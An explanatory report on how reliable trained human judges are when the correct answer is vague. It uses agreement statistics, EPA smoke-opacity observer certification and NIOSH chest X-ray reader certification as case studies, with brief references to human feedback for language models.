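# Reliability of trained human judgement where the right answer is vague or unknown

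## What it means to judge well without an answer key

Expert judgement is a trained person's assessment of something that no formula settles, such as how dark a plume of smoke is, whether a shadow on an X-ray means disease, or what mark an essay deserves. Training usually relies on reference cases, which have an agreed answer. Trainees judge these cases and compare their verdicts with the answers until the two match often enough. They then move on to cases that have no agreed answer.

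A trainee who does well on the reference cases may have learned to recognise the thing itself, and will then tend to be right about new cases too. Or the trainee may have learned to answer as the people who wrote the key would, mistakes included. A tester with an independent check on the key can tell which has happened while there are still answers to compare, but this becomes much harder once the answers run out.

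### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much this matters depends on the task. AI researchers, who need people to rate the output of language models, call tasks at the two ends of the range "crisp" and "fuzzy". Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described "fuzzy tasks that might not have one crisp, correct answer". His examples were deciding which of two chatbot replies is less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI system harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, build on Leike's distinction and place tasks on a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so somebody can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts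 may disagree about whether an answer is good. Working out what a research paper implies and, perhaps surprisingly, identifying the objects in a photograph are both fuzzy tasks.

A fuzzy task can be easy to judge. Almost anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, though few people could write down what makes the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues call this an easy-to-supervise fuzzy task. They reserve "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they think include much of the research on AI safety. A LessWrong post, *benchmarking real work*, uses "fuzzy" more loosely for whatever is hard to evaluate. That usage groups tasks that lack a clear criterion with tasks that are slow to check, such as verifying a 200-page proof, which may take months even though the standard for correctness is crisp.

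A fuzzy question can still have a correct answer. As Leike put it, "the ground truth is out there somewhere", but people usually cannot find it. (Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, established independently of the judge under test.) Whether an AI system's actions hurt somebody is a fact even if nobody recorded it, and a judge can be right or wrong about it without anyone knowing. Which of two replies is less offensive may depend on who reads them. If it does, somebody has to decide whose reaction counts before either answer can be right.

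### Four kinds of standard

To test judges, a tester compares their answers with a reference standard. This may be an instrument reading, an outcome that becomes known later, or a panel's verdict, but sometimes there is none.

The strongest test of a judgement is to compare it with an instrument's measurement of the same property at the same moment. The tester learns how far off each judgement was and in which direction, and after enough cases can separate consistent bias from random error. The results apply only to the conditions of the test. Judges usually work where there is no instrument, so someone has to argue that the cases in the field resemble the cases in the test. An instrument can also measure the wrong property accurately, as a thermometer does when the question is how ill a patient is.

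Many judgements are predictions, which can be checked once the outcome is known. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe a famous example, Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. When checked against outcomes that ranged from academic success to recidivism, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case.

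Outcomes also have weaknesses as a test of judgement. Luck can make a sound poker bet lose or a foolish one win, so the tester needs many outcomes. Often only some of them are visible. A bank, for example, finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repay, but not whether those it turned away would have. The judge may also cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions looked accurate because he was spreading the disease himself.

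When neither an instrument nor an outcome can check a judgement, testers commonly turn to other experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers who study professionals in the field mostly identify the skilled ones this way. For example, a fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far under that captain. Kahneman and Klein add that there must be evidence that the consensus reflects something objective about performance. Without it, a high score shows only that the judge agrees with the panel. If a panel is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a judge who never makes a mistake will match it on 90 of them. A judge who has absorbed the panel's errors will match it on all 100 and will look better. Leike also points out a practical limit. AI developers can pay more expert people to correct the labels of ordinary raters, but at some point they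 will be unable to find anyone more expert.

Without an answer key, a tester can still show a judge the same case twice, or show it to two judges. This can expose errors but can't prove that a verdict is right. If a case has one correct answer and a judge says yes the first time and no the second, one of those verdicts is false. If two judges disagree on 10 of 100 such cases, at least 10 of their 200 verdicts are false, though the tester can't tell which. Some statistical models estimate accuracy from agreement alone, but they rely on assumptions about how judges err.

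All of this assumes a single correct answer. Where there is none, judges may disagree without any of them being wrong, and their disagreement may be information about the case. It is hard to distinguish this kind of disagreement from the kind caused by error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), which deals with people who label data for AI systems, notes that annotators disagree to some extent even on tasks that look simple and objective, because of unavoidable human limitations.

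Leike describes a way to create a partial standard, which he calls tampering. An experimenter takes an answer of unknown quality and deliberately adds a flaw. The damaged version is most likely worse than the original, so the pair has a known order. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws natural, and an experiment from his time at OpenAI illustrates the worry. His team trained a language model to criticise code, using bugs that people had planted, and the model became better at finding planted bugs. In a harder test, the team checked whether the model's criticisms helped people tell working from failing code that a model had written, when they could not run it. People did slightly better on average, but chance could explain the difference.

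### Accuracy, reliability, bias and noise

Accuracy is how close a judgement is to the ground truth. Reliability is how consistent judgements are, either between judges (inter-rater) or within one judge over time (intra-rater). Bias is error that leans one way on average, and noise is unwanted scatter around that average. In the invented example below, four judges each lift a sack four times and guess its weight each time, without knowing that it is the same sack. The sack weighs 50 kg on a scale.

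| Judge | Guesses (kg) | Average | Bias | Noise (variance) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49, 50, 50, 51 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 59, 60, 60, 61 | 60 | +10 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| C | 38, 46, 54, 62 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 48, 56, 64, 72 | 60 | +10 | 80 | 180 |

The last column is the average of the squared errors, which equals the square of the bias plus the noise. Judge B is as reliable as judge A but, on this measure, less accurate than judge C, whose guesses span 24 kg. Averaging helps C, because C's four guesses have a mean of 50, but it doesn't help B. Without the scale, anyone could still compute the noise from the guesses alone, but not the bias, so there would be no reason to prefer A to B.

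Noise still makes judgements less accurate. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 experiment in which the psychologist L. R. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. The scores came from 861 patients whom others had classified independently. For each clinician, Goldberg built a statistical model that reproduced the weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then tested both on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since each model used only information the clinician also had, its advantage must come from applying the clinician's own policy consistently. Training that only makes judges more consistent can therefore make them more accurate too, as long as it doesn't change their bias. If it pulls them towards a faulty answer key, it may reduce noise but add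 bias.

### Why judges can agree and all be wrong

Four copies of judge B would agree on a weight of about 60 kg, and so would a fifth. Real judges become alike in this way when they share a teacher, an answer key or a misleading cue. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but were still too impressed by a player's appearance. If scouts all give appearance the same undue weight, they will agree more closely the more consistently they do it.

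Whole professions can be in this position. Physicists of the 19th century widely accepted that light travels through a medium, the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show how unreliable scientific judgement can be. A larger panel of physicists in 1880 would not have helped. A longer discussion would not have helped either, because reaching consensus raises agreement whether it moves the participants towards the truth or away from it.

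### Measuring agreement

Researchers can often measure only whether judges agree, so agreement statistics appear throughout the research on human judges. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, which can make them look more reliable than they are. Two judges who each say yes to 90% of cases at random will agree on 82% of all cases, on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that they could have achieved beyond chance:

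kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90 of 100 items and each says yes half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If they still agree on 90 items but each says yes 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

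The fall need not mean that the judges are worse. Two judges who err independently, and who are each right 95% of the time on both yes and no cases, would agree on about 90 items in 100 in either batch. But the lower figure is still a useful warning. In the lopsided batch, each judge says no to 10 items, but only 5 of these are the same, so when one judge says no, the other agrees only half the time. If the rare no is the verdict that matters, as when it means that a part is unsafe, 90% agreement makes the judges seem much more reliable than they are.

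For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Suppose examiners mark a varied pile of essays. The variance between the essays is 1 and the variance of the examiners' errors is 0.5, which gives an ICC of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Then they mark a pile of more similar essays, with a variance of 0.25. The examiners' error variance is the same as before, but the ICC drops to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. Averaging the marks of four examiners per essay would divide the error variance by four and bring the ICC back to 0.67. Readers therefore need to know whether a published ICC refers to single marks or to averages.

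In practice, the formula counts any differences the judges perceive in common as "real differences" between the items. If every examiner unconsciously rewards long essays, for example, length counts as a real difference and raises the ICC. The ICC does not change if every examiner marks ten points too high.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among judges with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of judges and any type of scale. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

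Researchers often attach verbal grades to these statistics, calling agreement "good" above a conventional threshold such as 0.6 or 0.8. The two judges above, who agreed on 90 items in 100, would pass a threshold of 0.6 on one batch of items and fail it on the other.

### When experience produces skill

Even when no measurement can show whether a judge is right, we can still ask whether the judge has ever had a chance to learn to be right. Kahneman came to this question after spending much of his career on experiments in which intuition fails, and Klein after spending much of his on fire commanders and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the wider field has formed a similar consensus since the 1990s, that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that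 can be specified.

Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for skilled judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning that what the judge can observe has a stable relationship to what is true or will happen. The judge must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection in an infant before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. There were real signs to learn, and the nurses got quick feedback because an infected infant soon shows obvious symptoms.

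Stock picking offers too little regularity for people to learn from, since the market price should already reflect any public information that would help. Long-range political forecasting has the same problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

A judge's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each of them. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell from the experience of an intuition whether it is correct, and that it is safer to examine the environment and the judge's history of learning it.

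That history may cover only part of the job. Auditors can be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker on soft data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. It matters for anyone who qualifies on one set of cases and then works on another, because neither the professional nor an observer can easily see where the skill stops.

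Fuzzy tasks often lack good feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe feedback on the long-term judgements of financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Feedback on a fuzzy task is inherently ambiguous because there is no clear criterion of success, so people who disagreed about a judgement may also disagree about whether events bore it out. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, allows that some fuzzy tasks have measurable later effects, such as a document on company culture that is hard to grade but might affect profit. Presumably that effect would be slow and hard to separate from everything else that affects profit. Griffin also points to a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is the most direct test of whether it works but could kill the patient, while testing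 it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what happens in the body.

The two conditions apply to intuition, which Kahneman and Klein treat as recognition, in which a cue calls up something in memory. A reviewer who checks an argument line by line isn't relying on recognition in this way, and may catch a kind of error they have never seen before. Still, in most fuzzy judgements the judge at some point simply has to decide how much weight to give a consideration, and the lack of feedback matters for that step.

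Reference cases can supply the feedback artificially. The trainee promptly gets a clear answer after every case, as Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires, and learns whatever pattern connects the cases with the answers in the key. That pattern is in the thing measured if an instrument produced the answers, but some of it may reflect only how the panel judges if a panel produced them.

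## Smoke readers certified on a measured plume

In the United States, an inspector can establish by eye that the smoke from a factory is thicker than the law allows. The inspector follows Method 9, a procedure of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for judging the opacity of a plume. Opacity is the share of light that the plume stops:

opacity = (1 − I / I₀) × 100%

I₀ is the light that enters the plume, and I is the light that leaves it along the same path. If 80% of the light gets through, the opacity is 20%. An instrument can measure opacity while a person judges the same smoke, so the correct answer does not depend on other observers' opinions.

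According to EPA's *Method 9* (1984), a chapter of the agency's quality handbook, Maximilian Ringelmann devised a chart of black grids on a white background in the late 1800s to measure black smoke from coal-fired boilers. The US Bureau of Mines adopted the chart in the early 1900s, and in the 1950s regulators extended the idea to smoke of other colours. Under Method 9, observers state a percentage without using the chart.

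### Training and the test

Candidates learn at a "smoke school", where a machine makes smoke of any opacity from 0 to 100%. It vaporises fuel oil for white smoke and burns toluene incompletely for black smoke, and an operator adjusts the flow to set the opacity. A lamp in the stack shines through the smoke onto a light sensor that responds to colours much as the human eye does. The machine is a calibrated simulator, a device that produces cases whose true value somebody has measured or set in advance.

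Under EPA's *Method 9*, the operator calibrates the smoke meter at 0% and 100% opacity before every test and afterwards corrects any drift of more than 1 point. Filters of known opacity are used to check the range in between, where the meter may be off by up to 3 points. The readings used to grade candidates can therefore be wrong, but these errors are small compared with those the test allows candidates.

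The EPA handbook recommends that the instructor first announce the opacity of a series of plumes. Trainees then judge four plumes themselves and hear the correct values straight away. Most should be ready for the test after a few such sets. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, this is close to ideal practice because the smoke provides valid cues and the feedback is immediate and clear.

In the test, candidates see 25 black plumes and 25 white ones, in random order within each colour, and estimate the opacity of each in steps of 5 points. To pass, a candidate must make no error above 15 points and have an average error of at most 7.5 points for each colour. The average ignores whether each error is too high or too low. Du, Rood and colleagues computed it this way in *Quantification of Plume Opacity by Digital Photography*, when they put a camera through the same test. The table shows how four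 invented candidates might do on the 25 plumes of one colour.

| Candidate | Errors (points) | Largest error | Average error | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 on 24 plumes, +20 on one | 20 | 5.6 | +5.6 | Fail |
| B | +5 on all 25 | 5 | 5.0 | +5.0 | Pass |
| C | +5 on 13, −5 on 12 | 5 | 5.0 | +0.2 | Pass |
| D | +5 on 13, +10 on 12 | 10 | 7.4 | +7.4 | Pass |

Candidate A's average error is (24 × 5 + 20) / 25 = 5.6 points, well within the limit, but A fails because of the one error of 20 points. A must repeat all 50 plumes, including those of the other colour. The rule on single errors fails people who are usually close but occasionally misjudge a plume badly, which an average can hide.

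B and C get the same score, but their errors differ in kind. An inspector at a plant averages 24 readings, so C's errors would mostly cancel out, while B's would remain in full. D passes with an even larger bias than B's. The test limits bias but doesn't measure it, although an examiner could calculate it from the same 25 answers by averaging the signed errors.

The score may also overstate candidates' skill. Method 9 sets no limit on the number of attempts, and the handbook only suggests extra training for people who have failed 10 runs. If a candidate has a 20% chance of passing any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of passing at least once in 10 is 89%. Candidates can also take the test straight after practising on the same machine, while the certificate lasts six months before they have to pass again. Doctors certified to read chest X-rays for dust disease must also retest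 periodically.

### Reading smoke at a plant

Much of Method 9 consists of rules that make a plume at a plant look as much as possible like a plume at smoke school. The observer stands far enough away for a clear view, with the sun behind them, and looks across the plume at roughly a right angle. Looking along the plume would make it seem more opaque, because the observer would be looking through more smoke. Only one plume should be in the line of sight.

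Water droplets in steam block light but do not count as pollution. If steam is visible as soon as the plume leaves the stack, the observer reads the smoke beyond the point where the steam disappears. If the steam forms further out, the observer reads the smoke at the outlet.

The observer glances at the densest steam-free part of the plume every 15 seconds, without staring at it in between, and writes down the opacity to the nearest 5 percentage points. The result is the average of 24 consecutive readings, which cover six minutes. The observer also records the wind, the sky and the background, and sketches where he or she stood.

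Rules cannot guarantee that observers will have a good background to view a plume against. The EPA warns that a plume looks most opaque, and observers judge it most accurately, when it contrasts with the background. As the contrast falls towards zero, so does the apparent opacity, and observers underestimate the true opacity.

This happens because smoke affects light in two ways. It stops part of the light from the sky behind it, and it also scatters light from elsewhere towards the viewer. In the model that Du and colleagues use for a plume in front of a uniform sky, the two effects combine as follows:

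plume brightness / sky brightness = 1 − opacity × (1 − K)

K stands for how strongly the smoke scatters light towards the viewer. With K set at 0.16 for black smoke and 1.4 for white, a plume at 50% opacity would look 42% darker than the sky if black and 20% brighter if white. If K were 1, the plume would be as bright as the sky at every opacity and therefore invisible. White smoke in front of white cloud can come close to this, and an observer who judges opacity by how much the plume stands out will underestimate it.

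Something like this may have happened at a cement plant in Egypt, Pennsylvania, in July 1974. EPA's *Visible Emission Testing at Four Portland Cement Plants* (1974) describes how two observers, who had qualified the month before, watched the plant's seven stacks. From a roof, they saw five of the stacks against dark trees and noted occasional emissions of about 5%. Late in the afternoon, one observer went down to the ground, where the background was partly cloudy sky, and saw no emissions. The other stayed on the roof and kept recording an occasional 5%. Their height and viewing angle also differed, and 5% is the smallest step on the scale, but the readings differed in the direction the EPA warns about.

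Observers must record the background, but Method 9 does not require them to find a contrasting one. The EPA points out that a low reading makes it less likely that a plant operator will face a citation because of an observer's mistake. But low readings also mean that some plants may exceed the limit without anyone noticing.

### Trials against a meter in the stack

Passing the test shows that someone can judge smoke from a smoke machine. To find out how accurate qualified observers are in general, and whether their skill carries over to real plants, researchers compared their readings with those of meters in 769 trials. In each trial, an observer made 25 readings, and the researchers subtracted the average of the meter's 25 recordings from the observer's average.

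Observers read 133 sets of black plumes, all at smoke generators. They also read 636 sets of white plumes, of which 170 were at smoke generators, 168 at a coal-fired power plant and 298 at a sulphuric acid plant. The observer's average was less than 5 points too high in 99% of the black-plume sets and 95% of the white-plume sets. It was less than 7.5 points too high in all of the black-plume sets and 99% of the white-plume sets.

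The EPA does not report the white plumes at the plants separately, but its overall figures put an upper limit on the errors there. About 32 of the 636 white sets (5%) were too high by 5 points or more. Even if all 32 came from the two plants, they would make up only about 7% of the sets there. Similarly, at most slightly more than 1% were too high by 7.5 points or more. So certified observers rarely overestimated the smoke by much at a working plant. Most of the professions in this report cannot offer this kind of evidence.

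These results come from only two plants, however, and from white smoke seen against a contrasting background. Method 9 doesn't give the number of observers. If a few people produced most of the 466 sets, the results are weaker evidence about observers in general.

More seriously, the published figures cover only positive errors. A set of readings that was 20 points too low counts as one "with a positive error of less than 5 percent opacity". The EPA wanted to know how often an observer might wrongly accuse a plant, so it could ignore readings that were too low. But nobody can calculate observers' bias or scatter directly from these figures.

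If the errors on white plumes followed a bell curve, which they may not have, the two percentages would fit an average error of about −1 point and a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of a little under 4 points. Because the EPA rounded the percentages, the average error could be anywhere from about −4 to +1 points, and the standard deviation from about 2.5 to 5.

If the estimate is roughly right, many sets probably had an error that ran through all 25 readings, perhaps from the observer or the light, and these shared errors caused most of the scatter. Averaging 25 independent errors divides their standard deviation by five, so independent errors alone would produce a spread of even 2.5 points between averages only if single readings had a standard deviation of 12 points or more. An observer that erratic would be unlikely to pass the certification test.

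### What a reading of 24% or 28% proves

The EPA says that anyone deciding whether a plant broke an opacity limit must take the method's accuracy into account. Suppose the limit is 20% and an inspector's average for a white plume is 24%. If the plant is complying, the inspector read the plume at least 4 points too high. In the trials, 5% of the sets of readings on white plumes were too high by 5 points or more, so at least 5% were too high by 4 points or more. The inspector's average is a reason for suspicion, but an honest and competent observer could have produced it at a plant within the limit.

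If a plume is within the 20% limit, an average reading of 28% is at least 8 points too high. In the trials, only 1% of the sets of readings of white plumes were too high by at least 7.5 points, and none of the sets for black plumes were. An average of 28% is therefore strong evidence of a violation, provided that the observer worked under conditions like those of the trials.

The strength of this evidence also depends on how many plants operate close to the limit, so the 1% is not the probability that a plant with such a reading was complying. If inspectors read 1,000 white plumes of exactly 20% opacity and 10 plumes of 30%, they would read about 10 of the first group and at most 10 of the second at 27.5% or more. At least half of these high readings would then come from plants within the limit. The example is extreme, because a plant that emits well below 20% would need a much larger error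 to get such a reading.

A reading below the limit is harder to interpret. An average of 16% may mean that the plant is complying, or that its smoke is at 25% opacity against a pale sky. The trials give no figures that would help tell which.

Low limits are also harder to enforce. With a margin of 7.5 points, an inspector needs an average reading of 27.5% to be confident that smoke exceeds a 20% limit, which is a little over a third above the limit. For a 10% limit, the average must be 17.5%, or three-quarters above the limit. The cement industry challenged the 10% limit in court.

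### Two objections in court

In December 1971 the EPA limited new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into the kiln and to 10% opacity. Opacity was cheaper to check. One company told the agency that measuring the dust from a single baghouse, the filter unit that cleans a kiln's exhaust, cost about $10,000 to $15,000, whereas a trained observer could read the plume from a distance. Cement makers sued, arguing among other things that inspectors could not tell with reasonable accuracy whether a plume was at 10% opacity.

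In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Leventhal (1973) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the accuracy of the observations was the critical question. The manufacturers had presented the results of a federal test in which six trained smoke inspectors judged white plumes of known opacity. All six saw smoke in a plume of 0% opacity, and three rated it above 20%. Five also rated a 20% plume too high, two of them at almost 40%.

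These results look far worse than the EPA's. Errors on the first plume could only be upward because it was a 0% plume, but that does not explain the errors on the second, so the inspectors seem to have shared a bias. But the test dates from 1967 at the latest, before the EPA existed, so none of the six had passed Method 9's certification, and three of them would have failed it on the 0% plume alone.

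Leventhal noticed that this evidence didn't quite fit the manufacturers' argument. It suggested that people read opacity badly in general, while the manufacturers claimed that they did so at low values. The EPA had done no better. It had only pointed out that many states had opacity limits, and the ones it cited were all 20% or higher. The court sent the standard back and asked the agency to show that observers could measure 10% opacity "within reasonable accuracy".

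After more tests with trained observers, the EPA kept the 10% limit but allowed 20% in certain extreme circumstances. The industry sued again, and its lawyers gave the judges a list of questions, which appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Train* (1975). In the last one, they asked how opacity could be a valid standard when it does not reliably correlate with pollution and when qualified observers disagree substantially about the same plume. The court was not persuaded that opacity was too unreliable to use, and upheld the standard. It also stressed that it reviews technical matters with restraint, so its finding that the EPA's reasoning was adequate doesn't add evidence that the readings are accurate.

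The lawyers' question combined two objections that need different answers. One is that observers disagree, which is a measurement problem. The EPA can measure the disagreement by comparing observers with a meter, and can reduce it by training them better or replacing them with a machine. The other objection, about pollution, would stand even if every observer matched the meter exactly, because the meter also measures only opacity.

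A plume's opacity can easily change while the amount of dust stays the same. Suppose a kiln's exhaust leaves through a stack one metre wide and blocks 20% of the light. If the same gas and dust left through a stack two metres wide, the light would have to cross twice as much smoke of the same concentration. The second metre would let through 80% of the 80% that passed through the first, or 64%, so the opacity would be 36%. The kiln would exceed a 20% limit without emitting any more dust.

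Opacity also depends on particle size. According to the EPA handbook, particles about as wide as a wavelength of visible light, 0.4 to 0.7 thousandths of a millimetre, scatter the most light and so cause the highest opacity. A plant that emits coarser dust can therefore release more dust by weight than one that emits particles of this size and still have a clearer plume.

Opacity may still be useful as a one-way test. Du and colleagues report that opacity limits are said to be more lenient than the corresponding limits on mass. If so, a plant that breaks the opacity limit is probably also emitting more dust than the mass limit allows, although a clear plume doesn't prove that it is within that limit.

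Lawmakers can partly avoid the question of whether opacity tracks pollution by making opacity itself the offence. Leventhal distinguished this from using opacity to spot possible violations. When opacity is the standard, a prosecutor only has to show that the plume was too opaque. But the question still matters if the purpose of the limit is to reduce pollution.

### Cameras and virtual reality

Keeping observers certified is expensive. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, put the cost of smoke school at about $350 per student, plus travel and five days of missed work, twice a year. For the 35 students at Hill Air Force Base, the fees alone would come to $24,500 a year.

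A camera doesn't need to requalify every six months, and it keeps a picture that someone else can examine later, whereas an observer leaves only a list of numbers and a description of the scene. Du and colleagues twice tested their camera system against the meter of a smoke generator in Illinois. In July 2003 they put black and white boards behind and beside the plume to create contrast, and photographed it with two cameras. The average error was between 2.2 and 4.3 points, depending on the camera and the method of calculation, and the two cameras differed by an average of 3.0 points.

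In April 2004, researchers tested one camera at a smoke school under an overcast sky, with strong wind and some rain. With only a dark roof and the sky as background, the average error rose to between 3.5 and 5.4 points. The largest error was 14.8 points, so the camera would have passed the test for human observers, though only narrowly on that plume.

The camera also had trouble with white smoke under a bright overcast sky, but it overestimated the opacity, which people tend to underestimate. Its software compared the contrast between roof and sky seen through the smoke with the contrast seen beside the smoke. White smoke barely stood out from the bright sky in the camera's images, so the contrast through the smoke came out too small and the opacity too high.

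The experiment did not include human observers, so it cannot show that cameras are more accurate than people. It also tested only smoke from a generator, so the EPA's 466 sets with human observers are more directly relevant to working plants.

Camera systems have nevertheless gained official status. Dolan's (2022) vendor slides, *Visible Emission Management*, list one as the EPA's Alternative Method 082, and the standards body ASTM (2023) publishes a standard for measuring opacity with digital cameras. But the EPA's *Method 9* page, last updated in February 2026, still lists the visual procedure, which relies on human observers, among the agency's official test methods.

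According to sponsored content in BIC Magazine, the EPA in August 2024 approved a virtual-reality system from Compliance Assurance Associates for qualifying observers, as an alternative to smoke school in the field. The article says that people trained on the system were at least as accurate as traditionally certified observers. In a January 2026 email included in correspondence from the EPA (2026), the developer of another virtual-reality system refers to earlier approvals involving Compliance Assurance Associates and a company called VR Smoke School.

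Virtual reality can show every candidate exactly the same plumes against many backgrounds, including the pale skies that cause the most trouble. But candidates are judging an image on a screen, which may not reproduce the brightness of a real sky. The EPA's trials tested people who had qualified on real smoke, so they don't show whether the skill carries over from a headset to a factory. Finding out would require repeating the trials with people who qualified in virtual reality, at working plants with a meter in the stack, and this time publishing the negative errors as well.

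## Doctors certified to read chest X-rays for dust disease

People who breathe in mineral dust at work for years can develop pneumoconiosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Coal dust causes black lung, silica causes silicosis and asbestos causes asbestosis. On a chest X-ray the scars show up as small spots, called opacities, which early on are hard to tell from normal lung texture. Doctors who read these X-rays for the US government qualify by being tested against other doctors' readings, whereas smoke inspectors are tested against a light meter.

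In 1969 Congress passed a law that entitled coal miners to regular chest X-rays, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) ran the screening. *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program* (Halldin, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes how it began. An "A reader" at the local clinic read each film first. A "B reader", one of 24 radiologists with long experience of dust disease, read it second, and a "C reader" decided if the two disagreed. NIOSH found that doctors' readings still differed too much. Doctors had trouble telling healthy lungs from the mildest disease, and those with less training tended to see more disease. Between 1974 and 1976 Johns Hopkins University developed an exam for NIOSH, and doctors who pass it are still called B readers.

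### A scale defined by pictures

B readers use a scale that the International Labour Organization (ILO) first published in 1950. Its main part grades profusion, the density of small opacities, in four categories from 0 (no sign of pneumoconiosis) to 3. Readers write down two numbers, first the category they chose and then any other category they seriously considered. This splits each category into three (category 1 becomes 1/0, 1/1 and 1/2), making 12 steps in all.

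A reader who chooses category 0 after considering category 1 writes 0/1, and one who chooses 1 after considering 0 writes 1/0. Only 1/0 counts as consistent with pneumoconiosis, so the most important cutoff on the scale falls between two readings that doctors give when they are unsure.

The ILO also supplies standard images of each category. The reader puts the patient's film next to them and decides which it most resembles, whereas smoke inspectors have to memorize their scale. If the images and the written definitions of profusion conflict, the images take precedence, so "category 2" means about as many spots as in the category 2 image.

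A reading is therefore different from a diagnosis, because how closely a film resembles a picture is partly a matter of convention, while the presence of dust disease is a fact about someone's lungs. Other illnesses can cause the same spots, as can a shallow breath during the X-ray. The ILO warns that its scale does not define disease for compensation purposes.

### An exam scored against experts

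Until recently, candidates classified 125 films in six hours. Two of the exam's six parts measured things that the smoke readers' test does not. One scored a candidate's bias towards seeing more or less disease than an expert panel, and the other scored the noise in the candidate's differences from the panel.

Halldin and colleagues found that between 1987 and 2018 candidates passed the first exam 40.4% of the time, and certified readers passed the renewal exam 82.6% of the time. Candidates who passed and those who failed missed small opacities equally often, in about 7% of cases. But false alarms were about 2.3 times as common as misses among those who passed and 4.5 times as common among those who failed, which works out to roughly 16% and 31%.

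The exam thus mainly excluded doctors who saw more disease than the panel did. This made the remaining readers more accurate if the panel was right, but if the panel tended to overlook early disease, the exam would have excluded some of the doctors who noticed it.

NIOSH introduced a new exam in February 2020, with 72 digital images and some multiple-choice questions. Candidates must pass all five parts, which cover the concepts behind the scale, image quality, small opacities, large opacities and changes to the pleura (the membrane around the lungs). NIOSH states that the correct answers are "based on how the ILO experts classified test images", and it often gives partial credit for answers that are close to correct. The certificate lasts five years. Candidates who fail may retake the exam as often as they like, usually after a 90-day wait.

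Laney, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Efforts to Enhance Participation in the National Institute for Occupational Safety* that 69% of the 226 US doctors who had taken the new exam passed at the first attempt. The higher rate may reflect better study materials, different candidates or an easier exam, so it doesn't show that new readers are more skilled. The number of readers also fell from 772 in 1993 to 189 in 2025.

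The programme also survived mass layoffs at NIOSH. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off close to 900 of the institute's 1,000 employees. Later that year it brought back the staff of a health monitoring programme for miners, and in January 2026 it rescinded the remaining layoffs, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of laid-off researchers at US workplace safety center are being reinstated*. NIOSH has scheduled exams for 2026.

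The readings are used in national statistics. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report by campaigners for miners' safety, cites NIOSH findings from August 2026 that 32% of veteran underground coal miners in Central Appalachia have black lung, over 60% more than in NIOSH's previous report, in 2018. Consistent readers may be enough to detect a trend like this. If they all read slightly too high in both periods, the 32% would be wrong but the rise would probably still be real. A shared bias is more serious for a miner who claims compensation, because it could decide the claim.

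### How far readers agree

Certified readers still differ in how they classify X-rays. *The NIOSH B Reader Certification Program* (Wagner, Attfield and colleagues, 1992) noted substantial variability among people who had passed. In the US Navy's asbestos screening, 33 B readers classified about 279,000 X-rays between 1990 and 2004. One reader reported pneumoconiosis in under 2% of films and another in over 32%. They did not all read the same films, so part of that range may reflect real differences between workers.

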